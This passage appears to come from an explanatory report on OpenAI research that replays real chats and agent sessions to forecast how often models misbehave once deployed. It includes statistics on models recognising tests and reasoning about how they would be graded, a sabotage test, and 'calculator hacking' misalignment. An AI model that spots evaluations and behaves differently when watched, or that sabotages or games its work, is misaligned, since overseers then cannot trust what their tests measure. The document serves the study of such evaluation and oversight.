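| Another copy of the model classified the conversation as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | About 100% |
| The model's reasoning stated that it was being tested for alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% and 26.8% |
| The model reasoned about how someone might check or grade it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 76% and 62% |

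Almost all of the 26.8 percent came from one test about sabotage, which supplied more than half the examples in its group. Several other tests in the group had a rate of zero, but the classifier identified even those as tests nearly every time, often from obvious features such as exam-style questions.

Deployment simulation can't replace tests for rare harms. In OpenAI's experiments, it could not measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a replay of one million, so developers would have to provoke it. There is also little evidence so far that the audit for unfamiliar behaviour works. It would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that was the only new kind of misalignment the researchers identified in ChatGPT during the period, and it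 was fairly common.

### From chats to agent sessions

An agent session is much harder to replay than a chat, because the agent may use tools hundreds of times and each result depends on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on the real systems could also cause the harm the developer is trying to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools, and tested this method on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

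The researchers gave the imitating model the record of the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. They then showed a third model the real ending of a session and a simulated one, and asked which was real. It chose the simulated ending 11.6 percent of the time when the imitating model had none of these resources, and 49.5 percent of the time when it had all of them. A rate of 50 percent would mean that the third model could not tell the endings apart.

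When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions with the simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. This is encouraging, but replaying a model's own sessions is the easiest case. A new model may take different actions, which makes the original record less useful for working out how a tool would have responded. The researchers also made forecasts for GPT-5.5 but did not compare them with its later behaviour, so the method's forecasts for agents have not been checked in the way that its forecasts for chats were, with partial success. The sessions came from a subset for which OpenAI had the complete code, which may not represent all its employees' work, let alone its customers'.

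Researchers outside the companies rarely have access to recent conversations. Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute by replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. The resulting estimates of field rates had an average error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold using OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9 percent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50 percent. An outsider can therefore use WildChat to get a rough idea of a chatbot's field rate, but not to settle a close comparison between models.

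Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Hiding that reasoning from the grader raised the average error for the misalignment categories from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the difference could be due to chance. Public collections of agent sessions, such as the one Baumann and colleagues built, might serve the same purpose for agents. Researchers would have to reconstruct the code and tools behind each session, then check their forecasts against real sessions that only the companies hold.
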